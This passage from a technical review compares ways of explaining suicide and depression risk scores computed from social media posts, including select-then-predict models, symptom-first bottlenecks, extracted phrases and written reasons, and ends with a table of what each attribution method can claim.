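A developer can also restrict which posts a model uses, rather than explain a finished model. In a select-then-predict model, one component chooses a few posts and another calculates the risk score from those alone. Li, Li and Gao (2026) note in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* that this restriction can enforce faithfulness by construction. Changing any other post cannot affect the score unless it changes the selection.

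Zhang and colleagues' model works this way, since it discards all but the 16 posts closest to its depression templates. This did not seem to reduce accuracy. Its F1 was 70.3, compared with 62.5 when it used posts chosen by a clustering method and 63.0 for a model that used hand-designed features and had access to every post. They report the best of three runs for each method, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

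For each selected post, a display could also show the closest template, such as "I always cry". This explains why the post passed the filter, but not what the model did with it. The guarantee covers the 16 posts as a group and doesn't show which of them raised the score. Zhang and colleagues use attention for that, but only after a contextual encoder has mixed the 16 posts, so the usual doubts about attention as an explanation still apply, though to fewer posts.

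Another problem is that a selector trained together with the predictor can encode the answer in its choice of post. Suppose the selector reads the whole history and chooses a football post if the user has written about hopelessness, and a cooking post otherwise. The predictor then only has to learn that football means "at risk". Its score depends only on the football post, so the guarantee holds, but the clinician never sees the posts about hopelessness that determined the choice. The selector of Zhang and colleagues can't learn to do this because its templates and similarity measure are fixed before training.

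Even an empty selection can reveal a post's risk level. In the data for the IEEE BigData Cup, 611 posts have the lowest of the four risk levels. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators marked supporting phrases in 23 of these. That leaves 588 without any, which is also the total for the whole dataset, so every post without a marked phrase has the lowest level. A predictor given only the marked phrases could recognize most posts at that level because its input was empty.

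A researcher can check whether the selector is passing a code to the predictor by giving the selected posts to a second model trained separately from the selector. If the original predictor does well on these posts and the second model does poorly, the choice of posts probably carries information that their content does not.

### Models that score symptoms first

Clinicians tend to think in symptoms, so another option is to predict symptoms from the posts and calculate risk from the symptoms. Computer scientists call this design a concept bottleneck. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe it as one function that turns the input into scores for named concepts and another that predicts the outcome from those scores. If the second function is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the scores that anyone can check.

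In an invented example, a model gives a user symptom scores of 0.8 for hopelessness, 0.5 for irritability and 0.7 for poor sleep. It multiplies them by 2, 1 and 0.5, and adds a constant of −1.5:

$$2(0.8) + 1(0.5) + 0.5(0.7) - 1.5 = 0.95$$

The risk score is again 0.72. A clinician who knows that the hopeless-sounding posts were song lyrics could lower the hopelessness score to 0.2, and the risk score would fall to 0.44. Attention weights don't allow this correction.

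In a model that predicts risk from symptom scores, posts can affect the risk score only through those symptom scores. This doesn't show which post produced the 0.8 for hopelessness, so displaying the relevant posts would require another attribution method. The symptom scores may also be wrong, as they often were in Lee and colleagues' model. A precise score can also carry hidden information. If training rewards only accurate risk scores, the second decimal of the "sleep" score could come to indicate whether the user has mentioned a diagnosis. Training on symptom labels makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

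The guarantee also fails if anything bypasses the symptom scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Psychiatric Scale for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, built a model around the 15 items of a suicide risk scale that nurses use. They wrote 20 template sentences for each item. For every item, attention over the user's posts produces an averaged vector $h_i$, and the item's score is the similarity between $h_i$ and the item's own vector $r_i$. The next layer calculates

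$$\hat{h}_i = \text{ReLU}\big(W(\text{score}_i\, h_i + r_i) + b\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. A second attention step then averages the 15 results, and a small network predicts one of five risk levels.

This formula uses the vector $h_i$ as well as the score, so the prediction can depend on anything the posts contain. Two users with identical scores on all 15 items could get different risk levels. The scores measure similarity to the templates, not clinical severity, and the model trains on users' overall risk levels without labels for the individual items. Each item's attention weights sum to 1, so every item has a top post, even "Widow or Widower" for a user who never married.

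Wang and colleagues could remove the bypass by passing only the 15 scores to the final network, though this might reduce accuracy. They could also keep the extra information and report how much it matters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues include a separate channel for information that their named concepts don't cover, and their final layer adds the channel's effect to those of the concepts. If most of a user's risk score came through such a channel, a clinician would know that the named symptoms explained the score poorly.

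### Phrases from the 2026 BigData Cup

Four entries to the IEEE BigData Cup connect the risk level and the supporting phrases in different ways:

| Entry | How it chooses phrases | Connection to the risk level |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* | Keeps phrases that at least two of five models produce | Different models predict the level |
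| Shelat and colleagues | Seven models mark words in the post | They receive the predicted level, and hand-written rules can then adjust the level within the marked phrases |
| Li and colleagues | Scores exact phrases from the post | The predicted level limits the number of phrases |
| Hu and colleagues | Scores phrases near suicide-related words | The lowest level removes all phrases |

In all four, the model that predicts the level can read text outside the phrases, so none has the guarantee of a select-then-predict model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness". Grounding is still useful because a reviewer can be sure that the phrase is in the post, whereas a language model that writes freely might invent or alter a quotation.

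Li and colleagues also raised their system's agreement with annotators from 0.749 to 0.761 by reducing the average number of phrases per post from 1.35 to 1.01. This changed which phrases a reviewer sees but not how the system reaches the risk level, so a system can improve its phrases without becoming more faithful.

Hu and colleagues' rule keeps the two outputs consistent, but it can hide mistakes. In cross-validation, their system wrongly gave 37 posts the lowest level. It would also output no phrases for these posts, so a reviewer would see nothing to suggest that the level was too low.

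In Shelat and colleagues' system, the marked phrases are partly linked to the risk level, since a marked phrase contributes when one of the hand-written rules changes the level. Before deciding whether to also use the phrases to identify risk and protective factors, the researchers compared them with arbitrary text of the same length. The phrases helped no more than the arbitrary text, so the researchers left them out. A developer who deletes the phrases to see whether the risk level changes could also delete arbitrary text of the same length as a control.

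### Written reasons

A language model can also explain a risk score in prose, for example "The user describes several weeks of poor sleep and feels hopeless about work." This is easier to read than a list of numbers and can describe how symptoms combine. But a persuasive explanation may still be unfaithful, as Sun (2026) notes in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

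Tests on medical questions, such as those in *Walk the Talk?*, found exactly this, but there is little comparable evidence for risk scores from social media posts. Some existing work uses the word "faithfulness" differently. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on depression posts and measured how well their explanations matched clinical reasoning, which is a measure of plausibility.

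A model's written reasoning can influence its score only if the model writes the reasoning first, a method known as chain of thought, because the text then becomes part of the input to the score. A researcher can check whether it did by removing or changing a sentence of the reasoning and having the model produce the score again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to a reasoning model and could predict which parts of its reasoning affected the final response. But a sentence that affects the score can misdescribe the posts. For example, the model might write "poor sleep" because of a diagnosis in a post that isn't about sleep, and then base the score on that sentence.

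Sun also examined how reliable existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are, and argued that no single measure or form of explanation is enough for all uses. For a risk model, the most direct test is to rewrite a symptom in the posts and see whether both the score and the model's stated reason change.

Some developers may prefer to calculate attributions first and then have a language model turn them into sentences. The sentences can be no more faithful than the attributions. If the attributions were attention weights, the text might say that a helpful therapy session raised the risk, and the fluent wording would make the mistake harder to notice.

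### Claims each method can support

The costs below are for one user with 362 posts and a model that the developer has already trained, unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | Claim it can support | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | "The model gave this post a large share of the average" | None | The post may have lowered the score or had no effect |
| Contribution | "This post added this much to the total" | Almost none | Exact only with separate encoding and a linear final layer |
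| Leave-one-out effect | "Without this post, the score would have been this much lower" | 362 runs | Misses repeated evidence unless the developer removes posts in groups |
| Shapley value | "This is the post's share of the score, averaged over possible histories" | Often hundreds of runs or more, with sampling | Isn't the effect of deleting the post, and depends on the sampling |
| Integrated gradients | "This is the post's share of the difference from a baseline" | About 50 runs with gradients | Changes with the baseline |
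| AT2 | "Removing this post would probably matter more than removing that one" | About 64,000 runs once, then almost none | Adds nothing with a single attention head |
| Select-then-predict | "The score came from these posts alone" | A different model | The selector may encode the answer, and the posts' individual effects remain unknown |
| Symptom-first model | "The score came from these symptom scores alone" | A different model and, ideally, symptom labels | Other information may bypass the symptom scores or hide in them |
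| Extracted phrase | "The post contains these words, and they fit the risk level" | Usually a second model and annotated phrases | The risk model may not have used the words |
| Written reason | "This is a readable argument for the score" | One generated text | The argument may leave out or invent what affected the score |
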